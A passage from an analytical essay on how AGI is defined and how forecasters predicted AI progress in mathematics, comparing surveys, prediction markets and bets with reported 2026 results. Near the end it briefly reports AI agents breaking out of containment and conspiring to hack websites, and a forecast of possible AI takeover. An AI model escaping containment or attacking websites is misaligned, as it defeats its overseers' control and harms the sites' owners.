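| HLMI | Fails | Yes |
| Full automation of labour | Fails | Yes |
| LEAP, main wording | Fails | Yes, at the level of a strong professional |
| Metaculus's "general AI" | Fails at least three of the four tests | No |
| Levels of AGI | Superhuman at one narrow task, probably "Emerging" as a general system | No |
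| Sum of ten abilities | Partial credit | No, only up to calculus |

A system that is superhuman at one task does not meet the HLMI definition while people remain better at surgery or plumbing. It might not meet LEAP's definition even for the occupation of mathematician, because it would have to beat strong professionals at 90% of what they usefully do, and mathematicians also teach, supervise students and decide which questions deserve attention.

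The system would not meet the Metaculus criteria. With a clerk's level of knowledge, it could not score 75% in every field or 90% on the programming problems, and it has no way of assembling the car. It might pass the conversation test, since judges should find a good imitation of a clerk convincing. Its mathematical ability would not help there, because instantly proving a hard theorem for a judge would reveal that it was a machine.

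The system's rating on DeepMind's levels depends on which tasks are on the list. It is "Emerging AGI" if most of them come from skilled professions, because it does law and medicine at the level of someone without training, but it could be "Competent AGI" if most are ordinary office tasks. On the ten faculties of Burnell and colleagues, it would probably score near the middle of the sample of ordinary adults. DeepMind's two frameworks could give quite different impressions of the same system.

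On the sum of ten abilities, the system gets 10 points for mathematics plus whatever it scores on the other nine. If it averages 7 out of 10 on those, which is only an illustrative guess about office workers, its total is 10 + 9 × 7 = 73%. That is well above GPT-5's score, but the ability to prove new theorems adds nothing to it, because a system that was merely good at calculus would get the same 73%. Without the office skills, the total would fall to 10% for mathematics, plus perhaps two points for deduction and one for quick arithmetic.

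### Necessary and sufficient conditions

If AGI means the ability to do every task, as in HLMI, competence in mathematics is necessary for AGI but not sufficient, because mathematics is only one of the tasks. The same is true of full automation of labour and LEAP's main definition, because mathematician is only one of many occupations.

This has a consequence for forecasts. If HLMI can't arrive before machines do mathematics better and more cheaply than people, then for any year *t*

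P(HLMI by *t*) ≤ P(machines surpass mathematicians by *t*).

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) includes surpassing human mathematicians, so someone who gives machine mathematics a 30% chance by 2035 cannot consistently give HLMI a 40% chance by the same year. Once machines surpass mathematicians, the probability of machine mathematics is 1 and no longer limits the forecast for HLMI, but this alone does not require a higher forecast. A forecaster who doubted HLMI only because of robotics could accept every mathematical result of 2026 and leave the HLMI forecast unchanged.

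These definitions also require somewhat different mathematics from the work that made the news. A 90th-percentile mathematician has never solved a Millennium problem, so a machine could match such a mathematician on every ordinary task of the profession without proving the Riemann hypothesis. The definitions require something closer to AI Impacts' task of routinely generating and proving publishable theorems than to its task of solving one long-standing problem.

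If AGI means a system that can do "most economically valuable work", a phrase Sarma and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's charter, it may not need mathematics at all. Research mathematicians do a tiny share of that work, so a system could do most of it without ever proving a theorem. The definition doesn't settle whether anyone could build such a system without making it good at mathematics in the process, which is a factual question about how AI develops.

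Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as any AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. The mathematics-only system would qualify if it could make that much from its theorems. Hendrycks and colleagues reject this definition because a narrow product such as the iPhone can also earn billions. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a machine that does almost all work, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people. That is close to what AI Impacts calls HLMI, so under the Hendrycks definition AGI could arrive long before HLMI.

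### Whether AGI is too vague to forecast

AGI has so many definitions that some people doubt forecasts of it mean anything. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions that range from having intelligence comparable to a human's to outperforming the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2024 that he and his interviewer would "probably not agree on the month or even the year" of AGI's arrival. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes him as saying he no longer thinks of AGI as a moment in time.

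The usual reply is that forecasters predict whether a question's resolution rule will be met, and that rule can be clear even when the term "artificial general intelligence" is not. This is a good defence of Metaculus's question and a fair one of LEAP's, which at least specifies who will decide. It works less well for the AI Impacts surveys, which defined HLMI precisely but named no test or judge. Two people could therefore accept the definition and still disagree about whether HLMI had arrived.

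Forecasts do seem to depend on how artificial general intelligence is defined. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a median date of 2060 for a system that could pass four tests much like Metaculus's, except that it had to learn a video game instead of building the car. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, compares this with a survey of tournament participants soon afterwards, in which superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that AI would be able to cheaply replace all human labour, or would change the world as profoundly, by 2070. The two groups overlapped but were not identical, and the survey did not reward accuracy, but these differences are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap. Most of the superforecasters apparently thought that a machine could pass the tests and still be unable to take over most people's jobs.

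A question precise enough for anyone to settle, however, is usually narrower than what people wanted to know. Sarma and colleagues argue that this probably makes the dates on prediction platforms too early, because narrow targets are easier to hit. That is often true, but a narrow rule can also make the date later. Metaculus's tests include assembling a model Ferrari, so a system that could do every desk job would still fail if it could not do that.

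Better definitions would also leave much of the disagreement about timelines unresolved. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different timelines, even when they agree on what AGI means.

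## What forecasters predicted for each milestone

In 2023, AI researchers expected machines to beat people at every task slightly before any machine could solve a famous open problem in mathematics. In 2025, the typical expert on the LEAP panel thought AI would probably help solve a Millennium problem by 2040, and in spring 2026 the panel forecast AGI for around the middle of the century. Forecasters therefore disagreed about the order of the two milestones as well as the dates.

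Grace and colleagues ran the AI Impacts survey in October 2023. They received responses from 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading venues for AI research, about 15% of those they contacted. The LEAP panel is much smaller but answers new questions about once a month. It answered its Millennium question between 18 August and 15 September 2025 (LEAP, 2025) and made its AGI forecasts between 20 April and 11 May 2026. On Metaculus, anyone can enter a forecast and change it at any time, so its figures are dated by when someone looked them up.

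| Source | Asked | Who answered | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | About 250 AI researchers | Routinely generate and prove theorems that top journals would publish | 22 years (2045) |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 1,714 AI researchers | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | About 250 AI researchers | Solve a long-standing open problem | 27 years (2050) |
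| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 774 AI researchers | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| LEAP | August–September 2025 | 277 experts, 58 superforecasters | Solve a Millennium problem or substantially assist | About 20% by 2030 (both groups), 60% by 2040 (experts) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | LEAP's experts and superforecasters | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) |
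| Metaculus | July–October 2026 | Some 1,900 users | First "general AI" | November 2030 |

Single years in the table are medians.

### Why a famous problem came after HLMI

Each respondent to the AI Impacts survey considered only four of its 39 tasks and gave three year-probability pairs for each. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each set of three points, then averaged the curves for each task. The dates above are where the average crosses 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement, so someone else could get different dates from the same answers.

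The forecasts put HLMI before a solution to the Riemann hypothesis. This order looks wrong at first, because HLMI means doing every task better than people, and solving the Riemann hypothesis seems to be a task.

Different people supplied the two dates, so some of the three-year difference may be due to chance. But this can't explain much of it, because Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, and large random groups from the same population should give similar answers on average.

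A better explanation is that mathematicians aren't expected to solve such problems on demand, so a machine could qualify as HLMI without doing so either. The full question describes a machine that receives a list of famous unsolved problems and solves one "without more input from humans". (This would exclude the Riemann proof, which Alpöge guided, though perhaps not OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes.) On this reading the order makes sense, because machines would first overtake mathematicians, and a large supply of cheap machine mathematicians would then solve a famous problem a few years later.

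The three-year gap between 2047 and 2050 is also much smaller than the effect of how the survey framed its questions, so little can be concluded from which date comes first. The survey asked half of the respondents for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and the other half for the probability that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's within 34.

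The position of mathematics among the 39 tasks is more informative. The researchers expected AI to manage most of the tasks within ten years. They gave 12 years for working out the physical laws of a virtual world, 17 for wiring a new house and 19 for researching and writing a good machine-learning paper. Their two latest dates were for publishable theorems and the long-standing open problem. When they were asked to name an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over, "Computer and Mathematical" was the most common category of answer, with 91 responses. That category also includes programmers, so some of the 91 may not have meant mathematicians. Still, the typical respondent seems to have expected research mathematics to be one of the last things AI would learn to do.

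Defining AGI as full automation of labour reverses the order, because its predicted date of 2116 is 66 years after the date for the open problem. Whether AI researchers expected the mathematics before or after AGI therefore depends on the definition of AGI.

### LEAP's forecasts

LEAP's two forecasts need some arithmetic before they can be compared. The AGI dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. Given that it does arrive, the experts' forecast was 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each figure by 0.8 removes the assumption:

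- 0.8 × 25% = 20% by 2039
- 0.8 × 50% = 40% by 2050
- 0.8 × 75% = 60% by 2065

The unconditional forecast therefore reaches 50% in the late 2050s, later than the headline date of 2050. This estimate is approximate because it combines medians that may come from different people.

The experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium problem by around 2040, and about a 20% chance that AGI would arrive by then. The wording explains some of the gap, since AI could meet the mathematical standard by assisting a person. But the gap is large even though Clay's rules, with their two-year wait, make that standard harder to meet by any given date.

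The surveys were about eight months apart, and the panel's expectations rose in that time. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 in both the first wave, in summer 2025, and the wave with the AGI question. It used the statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale, on which level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. If views on AGI moved the same way, an AGI question in 2025 would have drawn even lower probabilities, and the gap would have been wider.

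The AGI forecasts closed on 11 May, four months before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. They can't show how the panel reacted to the autumn's results.

Individual forecasts varied widely around these medians. A quarter of the experts gave a Millennium problem at least an 81% chance by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. Across all of LEAP's early questions, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in expert forecasts to differences between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

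LEAP's 23% for a "rapid" scenario in 2030 is not comparable with the 20% for a Millennium problem by 2030, because it is not a probability. In the rapid scenario, AI would outcompete any human software engineer and finish years of research in days or weeks. In 2025 the average expert on the panel predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that this scenario best matched reality. An expert could give that answer while being nearly certain that most of the panel would choose a slower scenario. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which clarifies what the question asked, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report after critics complained.

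### How one superforecaster reached his numbers

Dan Mayland gave the Millennium Prize Problem milestone a 2% chance of being met by 2027 because the Clay Mathematics Institute waits two years before awarding a prize. His forecasts of 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040 depended on his view of AI, and FRI's interview with him shows how he formed it.

Mayland began with how often these problems are solved. Most are far older than Clay's list, and he put their average age at very roughly 100 years. In that time mathematicians had solved one of the seven. He didn't calculate a rate, but seven problems open for about 100 years each make 700 problem-years, with one solution. With six problems left, that implies a 6/700 chance of a solution each year, or a little under 1%, which comes to about 4% over five years and 12% over fifteen. A solution by people alone wouldn't count for LEAP's question anyway.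 Nearly all of Mayland's 40% must therefore have come from what he expected of AI.

He thought the hardest problems in Epoch's FrontierMath were somewhat closer to the Millennium problems than olympiad problems are, but when asked whether benchmark progress was a good guide, he said, "The honest answer here is I don't know." He also distrusted his own sense of how hard a problem is. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse, so a problem that people have failed to solve for a century might be within reach of a system that can apply enormous amounts of computation to it.

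Mayland based his forecast largely on a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Early in 2025 Hassabis said that his company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium problem, and later press reports suggested that he meant Navier–Stokes. Mayland had to decide whether this was inside knowledge or salesmanship, and he gave it substantial weight. He suspected that other panellists had not seen the remark, or that they had given more weight to the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules, which would explain why their median for 2030 was half of his.

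Finally he considered two reasons his forecast might fail. He might have believed too much hype, and larger models had stopped improving, or he might have overestimated how hard the problems were for a machine. He thought the second more likely, partly because DeepMind was already using AI on such problems and the AI was "not going to get worse".

His 2040 forecast also depended on his AGI timeline. He thought there was a good chance of extremely powerful AI by then, which might make the problems solvable. His reasoning has this form:

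P(problem solved) = P(powerful AI) × P(solved | powerful AI) + P(no powerful AI) × P(solved | no powerful AI)

Suppose a forecaster thinks powerful AI has a 70% chance of arriving by 2040, and that a given mathematical problem has a 95% chance of being solved if powerful AI arrives and a 45% chance if it doesn't. (These numbers are invented.) The overall chance of a solution is then 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 45% = 80%. If the forecaster lowers the chance of powerful AI to 40%, the chance of a solution falls to 65%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about mathematics. For anyone who reasons this way, a forecast about mathematics depends partly on a forecast about AGI.

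Forecasters who expected AGI early were not always confident about the mathematics. In March 2025 Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who later joined the LEAP panel, argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Yet he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027. Todd (2026) explains in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that he had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and "genuinely novel insights". He thought AI could be close to general ability and still lack the insight needed to solve a famous problem.

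### Whether the AI Impacts dates moved together

AI Impacts had run a very similar survey in 2022. Between that survey and the 2023 one, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. The dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved earlier by an average of one year, although 11 of them moved later.

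One might explain this by the distance of the dates. Most of the tasks were less than ten years away, so they couldn't move by 13. But the date for publishable theorems was more than 20 years away, and it didn't move either. Grace and colleagues tested the changes among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, after trimming extreme answers:

| Milestone | Years earlier in 2023 than in 2022 | Confidence interval |
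|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 12.5 | 7.6 to 17.4 |
| Full automation of labour | 37.5 | 13.1 to 62.0 |
| Machines can replace AI researchers | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2.9 | −4.9 to 10.8 |
| Generate and prove publishable theorems | −0.1 | −7.4 to 7.2 |

The estimated shift in the date for theorems is imprecise, and the true shift could be several years. Still, the top of the interval for that shift is just below the bottom of the interval for the shift in HLMI. This strongly suggests that the researchers became much more optimistic about general machine intelligence without becoming equally optimistic about mathematics. They also moved their predicted date for the replacement of AI researchers, their own job, about two decades earlier.

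ChatGPT and GPT-4 launched in the year between the surveys. Both were surprisingly good at conversation and programming but still poor at mathematics, so it was reasonable to change the forecast for HLMI and leave the one for proving theorems alone. But this made the 2023 date for HLMI almost as early as the date for theorems, which any machine meeting the definition of HLMI would have to be able to prove. The gap between the two dates was much larger in the 2022 survey.

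The survey first asked the open-problem question in 2023. A December 2024 round, with over 1,000 researchers, put that milestone at about 2054, according to Todd. That is four years later than the 2023 estimate. The difference could easily be noise, but researchers gave no sign of expecting a solution soon.

### Metaculus before the autumn

Metaculus's question about the first "general AI" has been open since August 2020, so it can show how one forecast changed over time. Saved copies of the page give these medians:

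| Copy of the page | Median date for general AI |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | January 2032 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 |
| July–October 2026 | November 2030 |

The March 2026 figure comes from a copy kept by the Longterm Wiki, and the others come from Metaculus. Between February 2025 and March 2026, the median forecast for AGI shifted later by more than two years. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in that period, so either progress in mathematics did not make the forecast earlier or something else outweighed its effect. In the latest copy, the median was back in 2030, but still slightly later than in February 2025.

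The forecast became more concentrated. In Metaculus's February 2025 copy, the middle half of the probability ran from October 2026 to April 2038. In the latest copy, it ran from March 2028 to October 2036. Some of the early dates became implausible as they approached with no sign of a general AI.

Metaculus also has a question about an easier milestone, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. According to The Decoder, this system must, among other things, solve the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from a picture and explore every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The Decoder reported that the median forecast had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. The median date then stayed one to three years away for several years, moving to December 2026 in a copy of the question from late 2024 and to September 2027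 in the latest copy.

The site's users predicted an even stranger order of events than the AI researchers did, though it was consistent with their definition of general AI. Mowshowitz reports that as late as July 2026, they expected the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem in mathematics, to be solved in the 2040s, at least a decade after their date for general AI. He warns that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so they probably expected a somewhat earlier solution.

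By November, the Navier–Stokes proof and OpenAI's October results had brought the Riemann date forward to 2035. Within days of the Riemann proof, prediction markets raised the chance that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, although he thinks 5% was too low. The most recent Metaculus forecast puts general AI in November 2030, but it was made before the Riemann proof.

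### The reasons forecasters gave for new AGI dates

Individual forecasters usually explain why they have changed their minds. In 2025 and 2026, their reasons were mostly about software and AI research.

In August 2025, a month after the olympiad gold medals, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) argued largely from the length of programming tasks that AI could complete. The evaluation organisation METR measures this as a time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. Ryan Greenblatt had thought the time horizon might already have reached eight hours. Instead, it was doubling about every 135 days, which was faster than the 185 days of 2024 but involved no very large jump. He relied more on this disappointing year for software agents than on the olympiad medals, which pointed in a different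 direction.

Opinion then changed quickly. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that he was preparing an episode on why timelines were getting longer when the change came. His example is the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who said in October 2025 that AI agents were "slop" and would need another decade to work. Two months later, after trying newer coding agents, Karpathy said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

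The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes detailed AI forecasts, made the sharpest revision of the autumn. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, reported only slightly shorter timelines. On 10 November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They name a METR report as the biggest source of the change. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues also mention many other factors, and the Navier–Stokes proof and the October results both appeared between the two updates, so the mathematics may have played some part.

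*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several other revisions prompted by the same report. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, predicted very rapid progress and a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz gave slightly less than even odds that AI able to take over AI research would arrive in 2027. He agreed with the direction of the revisions but thought they were late, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their own acceleration. He published this on 18 November, two days before Alpöge released the Riemann proof, so none of these forecasts could have been a response to the proof.

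A few people did cite mathematics. Yudkowsky took the Riemann proof as a warning, and Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, had written something similar after the Navier–Stokes result. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalled that twenty years earlier even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that it would be time to panic when AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, and when AI solved major mathematical problems, even the Millennium problems. Now that both had happened, he thought people should change their minds as they had promised, and he objected to those who kept naming further feats for AI to achieve first. His complaint about inconsistency is fair, but he gave no date for AGI, and because he cited the escaped agents alongside the theorems, it is unclear how much the theorems alone would have influenced him.

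On 21 November, the day after the Riemann announcement, Ramez Naam challenged that month's revisions in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compared popular forecasts with data on how AI performed at work inside OpenAI and Google. The length of task that AI should complete with 80% success, extrapolated from METR's benchmark, was 33 times what OpenAI had found in practice and 41 times what Google had found. Naam argues that real work is much messier than a benchmark and that the gap was growing. If he is right, the forecasters who moved their dates in November relied too heavily on tidy tasks, and the criticism would apply even more to anyone who moved them because of a theorem.

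## How accurate the mathematics forecasts were

Most forecasts underestimated how much AI would do in mathematics and how soon. A forecaster who gave a 5% chance to something that then happened may just have been unlucky. But nearly all the misses were in the same direction, so luck is a poor explanation. Whether this means the same people's AGI dates are also too late depends on why their mathematics forecasts were wrong.

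### Olympiad gold

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known outcomes. One of them asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI did so in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and the experts 8.6%.

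Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had already disagreed about the same event in November 2021. Christiano (2022) reported in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that he gave AI less than an 8% chance of gold at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. They staked credibility instead of money, and Christiano measured the stake in bits. If a forecaster gives an event probability *p* and it happens, the surprise is −log₂ *p* bits. A 50% forecast gives one bit, and each halving of the probability adds another. Yudkowsky's figure was twice Christiano's, so he came out one bit ahead when AI won gold. Had AI failed, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% probability of failure was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%.

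There was also a prediction market, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*.

| Forecaster | When | Chance of gold by 2025 | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% | 5.4 bits |
| Christiano | Early 2022 | 8% | 3.6 bits |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | 8.6% | 3.5 bits |
| Yudkowsky | Early 2022 | 16% | 2.6 bits |
| Manifold traders | About a week before the result | 45% | 1.2 bits |

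The traders did best, but they had three more years of evidence and seem to have made little use of it. Soon after the market opened, one trader reported pushing the price down from 58% to 40%, so the price ended up roughly where it had started. Another late forecast was better: in March 2025, the median for Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024) was December 2025. This forecast was close, but it is hard to score exactly because the models that reached the gold standard in July were not yet public.

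Christiano was sceptical because he thought the hardest olympiad problems would be very hard for machines, and he gave AI a 4% chance of solving one. Both companies' 2025 models failed on the sixth problem, which his rule usually counted as the hardest, so this belief held up better than his forecast for gold. Among human contestants, solving the hardest problems correlates closely with winning gold. Christiano recognised that machines might instead win gold by collecting points on easier problems, and he raised his gold forecast for that reason, but not by enough.

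### Benchmarks

The tournament also covered three language model benchmarks, and AI beat expectations on all of them. The superforecasters had given a 9.3% probability to the score that AI reached on MATH, a set of school competition problems, and the experts had given it 21.4%. For MMLU, which has exam questions from many subjects, the probabilities were 7.2% and 25%. For QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long texts, they were 20.1% and 43.5%.

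If these three outcomes and olympiad gold were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four. They were not independent, because better language models drove all of them, so the tournament supplies fewer than four separate surprises, and perhaps not many more than one. However closely the four were linked, their joint chance could be no higher than the 2.3% for gold. The error also went beyond mathematics, since the superforecasters found the MMLU score even less likely than the MATH score.

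Some forecasts of AI performance on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of research-level questions, were far too low, but one was very accurate. Yang-Hui He, who later wrote problems for the benchmark, recalls that when it launched in December 2024, AI was solving 2% of the questions, and people thought it would stay difficult for years and that AI would not get past 5%. Within months, AI was solving 10% to 25%. But when the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the best score at the end of 2025, the median answer was 40%. The actual score was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI.

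That survey's respondents were mostly junior AI professionals who expected very fast progress. They also had a good starting point, because OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best score to 24% around the time they answered. Christiano, by contrast, said in 2022 that he had almost no trend to extrapolate for the olympiad. Across the tournament's resolved questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, partly because many of those questions concerned things that change slowly.

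### Szegedy's extrapolation

In 2020 Christian Szegedy, a computer scientist at Google, predicted that computers would surpass people at proving theorems by 2030. He extrapolated from their surpassing people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s. Yang-Hui He says that he and his colleagues took the prediction for a joke.

Szegedy had told the mathematician Kevin Buzzard much the same thing a year earlier. Buzzard described the conversation in April 2019 in a discussion among Lean users, *AITP* (Commelin, Massot and colleagues, 2018). Szegedy expected computers to be better than humans at mathematics within ten years. He argued then that everyone had thought computer vision impossible twenty years before, and now there were self-driving cars. Another mathematician, Reid Barton, had heard similar claims and couldn't decide whether to give more weight to the AI researchers' knowledge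 of AI or his own knowledge of mathematics. When somebody suggested that AI might at least fill in the easy steps of formal proofs, even if it didn't prove the Riemann hypothesis, Buzzard called that a far more realistic goal.

Yang-Hui He now thinks Szegedy's estimate was conservative. That is right if surpassing people means proving theorems they could not. But AI still fails on most of the open problems people give it, so it has not yet surpassed mathematicians as thoroughly as chess programs surpassed chess players. Szegedy was much closer than the people who laughed, but his method deserves less credit because the history of chess and Go doesn't imply that theorem proving comes next, or that it comes after another twenty years.

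### The Litt–Besiroglu bet

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, has a reputation for resisting AI hype. In March 2025 he bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers as good as the best few of 2025, working autonomously and at about the cost of human experts. Litt gave 3:1 odds, which are fair if AI has a 25% chance of succeeding, so he presumably thought the chance was lower.

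Besiroglu (2025) gives the detailed terms in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper*. The papers must be in number theory and match what the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals, was publishing in 2025. The AI may use up to $100,000 of computing per paper and gets no detailed mathematical guidance. Litt will judge the outcome himself in March 2030. He explained in the comments that he wanted a rough test of whether the best models were better at research than top mathematicians, so AI would have to succeed repeatedly. The one exception was that people should expect him to lose if an AI autonomously proved "the Riemann hypothesis or something". He also said he would lean towards Besiroglu if the result was unclear.

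Besiroglu did not usually predict fast AI progress. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* records that he and Matthew Barnett offered a bet in 2022 against people who expected short AI timelines. One of the events that would count against the pair was an AI scoring above 90% on the MATH benchmark.

Litt was still sceptical after the olympiad medals of July 2025. Willison (2025) quotes him asking whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answering, "Obviously not," sixteen months before the proof arrived. He pointed out that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each olympiad problem, whereas good research takes months or years. The obstacles he listed included long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data, though he allowed that someone might soon remove some or all of them.

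He had changed his mind well before that. In a February 2026 statement, which Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) reproduces, he wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet," and said his view had shifted slowly over the previous year. He wrote this three months before AI's result on the unit distance problem and seven months before its result on Navier–Stokes, so he had much weaker evidence than we have now. In April, Manifold traders betting on the same terms gave Besiroglu a 63% chance of winning.

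The Riemann proof does not satisfy Litt's exception, because Alpöge guided the work. OpenAI's October results may count more strongly against Litt's forecast. By OpenAI's account, each cost far less than $100,000. Häggström notes that one of them concerns the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis and clearly belongs to number theory. Litt would still have to decide how autonomous the work was and whether AI can do it repeatedly.

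### The Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP

Almost nobody expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. In September 2024 the AI critic Gary Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might solve it at all. Forecasts that gave dates were not much more optimistic.

| When | Who | Forecast for a proof |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Metaculus, 21 forecasters | December 2059 |
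| July 2026 | Metaculus | 2040s |
| October 2026 | Terence Tao | 2050 |
| Days before the announcement | Metaculus | 2035 |

The first Metaculus figure comes from a separate question about all six open Millennium problems, so the column does not track one group's forecasts over time. Häggström reports Tao's figure second-hand, as something Tao "had suggested", and it may have been a passing remark. It is still striking that Tao, who knew the October results well, put the proof 24 years away.

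Claude did worse than any of them. When asked for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Mowshowitz says Claude later identified its largest mistake as not treating the question itself as evidence that a proof might already exist. Alpöge's timeline ends on 16 November, four days before he told anyone outside, so for part of that week Metaculus users were similarly giving a median date of 2035 for a theorem he had already proved.

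People were better at predicting that some famous problem would be solved than at predicting which one. In November 2025, Metaculus's users expected the next Millennium problem to be solved in September 2031 and the Riemann hypothesis in 2059. A month later, the few traders in Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* gave a 13% chance to a solution before 2027. That was low, but far better than any forecast for the Riemann hypothesis alone. Sceptics can also be right about a narrow question by accident. The price in Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* stood at 3% in April 2026, and those who bet against OpenAI were right because the proof came from Anthropic.

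The market on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, jumped. Traders then put the chance of an answer before 2028 at more than 50%, and the chance of one before 2027, only 37 days away, at 16%. These prices fit together oddly, because a steady 16% chance in every 37 days would add up to about 85% by the start of 2028. The traders seem to have thought that someone might already have a proof, and that progress would be slower if nobody did. That suspicion was reasonable after November, but Mowshowitz thinks 16% was too high, and that the odds for 2029 and later were too low to be consistent with the others.

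### Why the forecasts were too late

Some of the error comes from the forecasting sites. Forecasts that users never updated made Metaculus's Riemann date somewhat too late, though Mowshowitz doubts that updated ones would have been anywhere near 2026. The questions also drew few forecasters. Metaculus's question about an AI independently solving a Millennium problem had 17, with a median of December 2035. But Tao's estimate was only a month old, so outdated forecasts can't be the whole explanation.

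Resolution rules account for another part, since that Metaculus question depends on a journal and LEAP's depends on the Clay Institute. Even with the journal requirement, the Metaculus forecasters gave more than a 26% chance to a date before 2030, so they were less dismissive than their median suggests. The forecasts for olympiad gold and the benchmarks were also too late, even though no such requirement delayed their resolution.

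A more serious mistake was to use the history of human mathematics as the reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. Under a standard rule due to Laplace, the chance of success in the next year after *n* years without one is 1/(*n* + 2). The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years, which gives 1/169, or about 0.6%. The rule assumes that next year's attempts will resemble those of earlier years. In September OpenAI ran as many as 10,000 agents for about 88 hours on the Millennium problems. Had all of them worked the whole time, that would have been 880,000 hours, or some 440 working years for one person. An agent's hour is less productive than a number theorist's, and the effort failed on the Riemann hypothesis, but a base rate from the years when only people were trying was no longer much of a guide.

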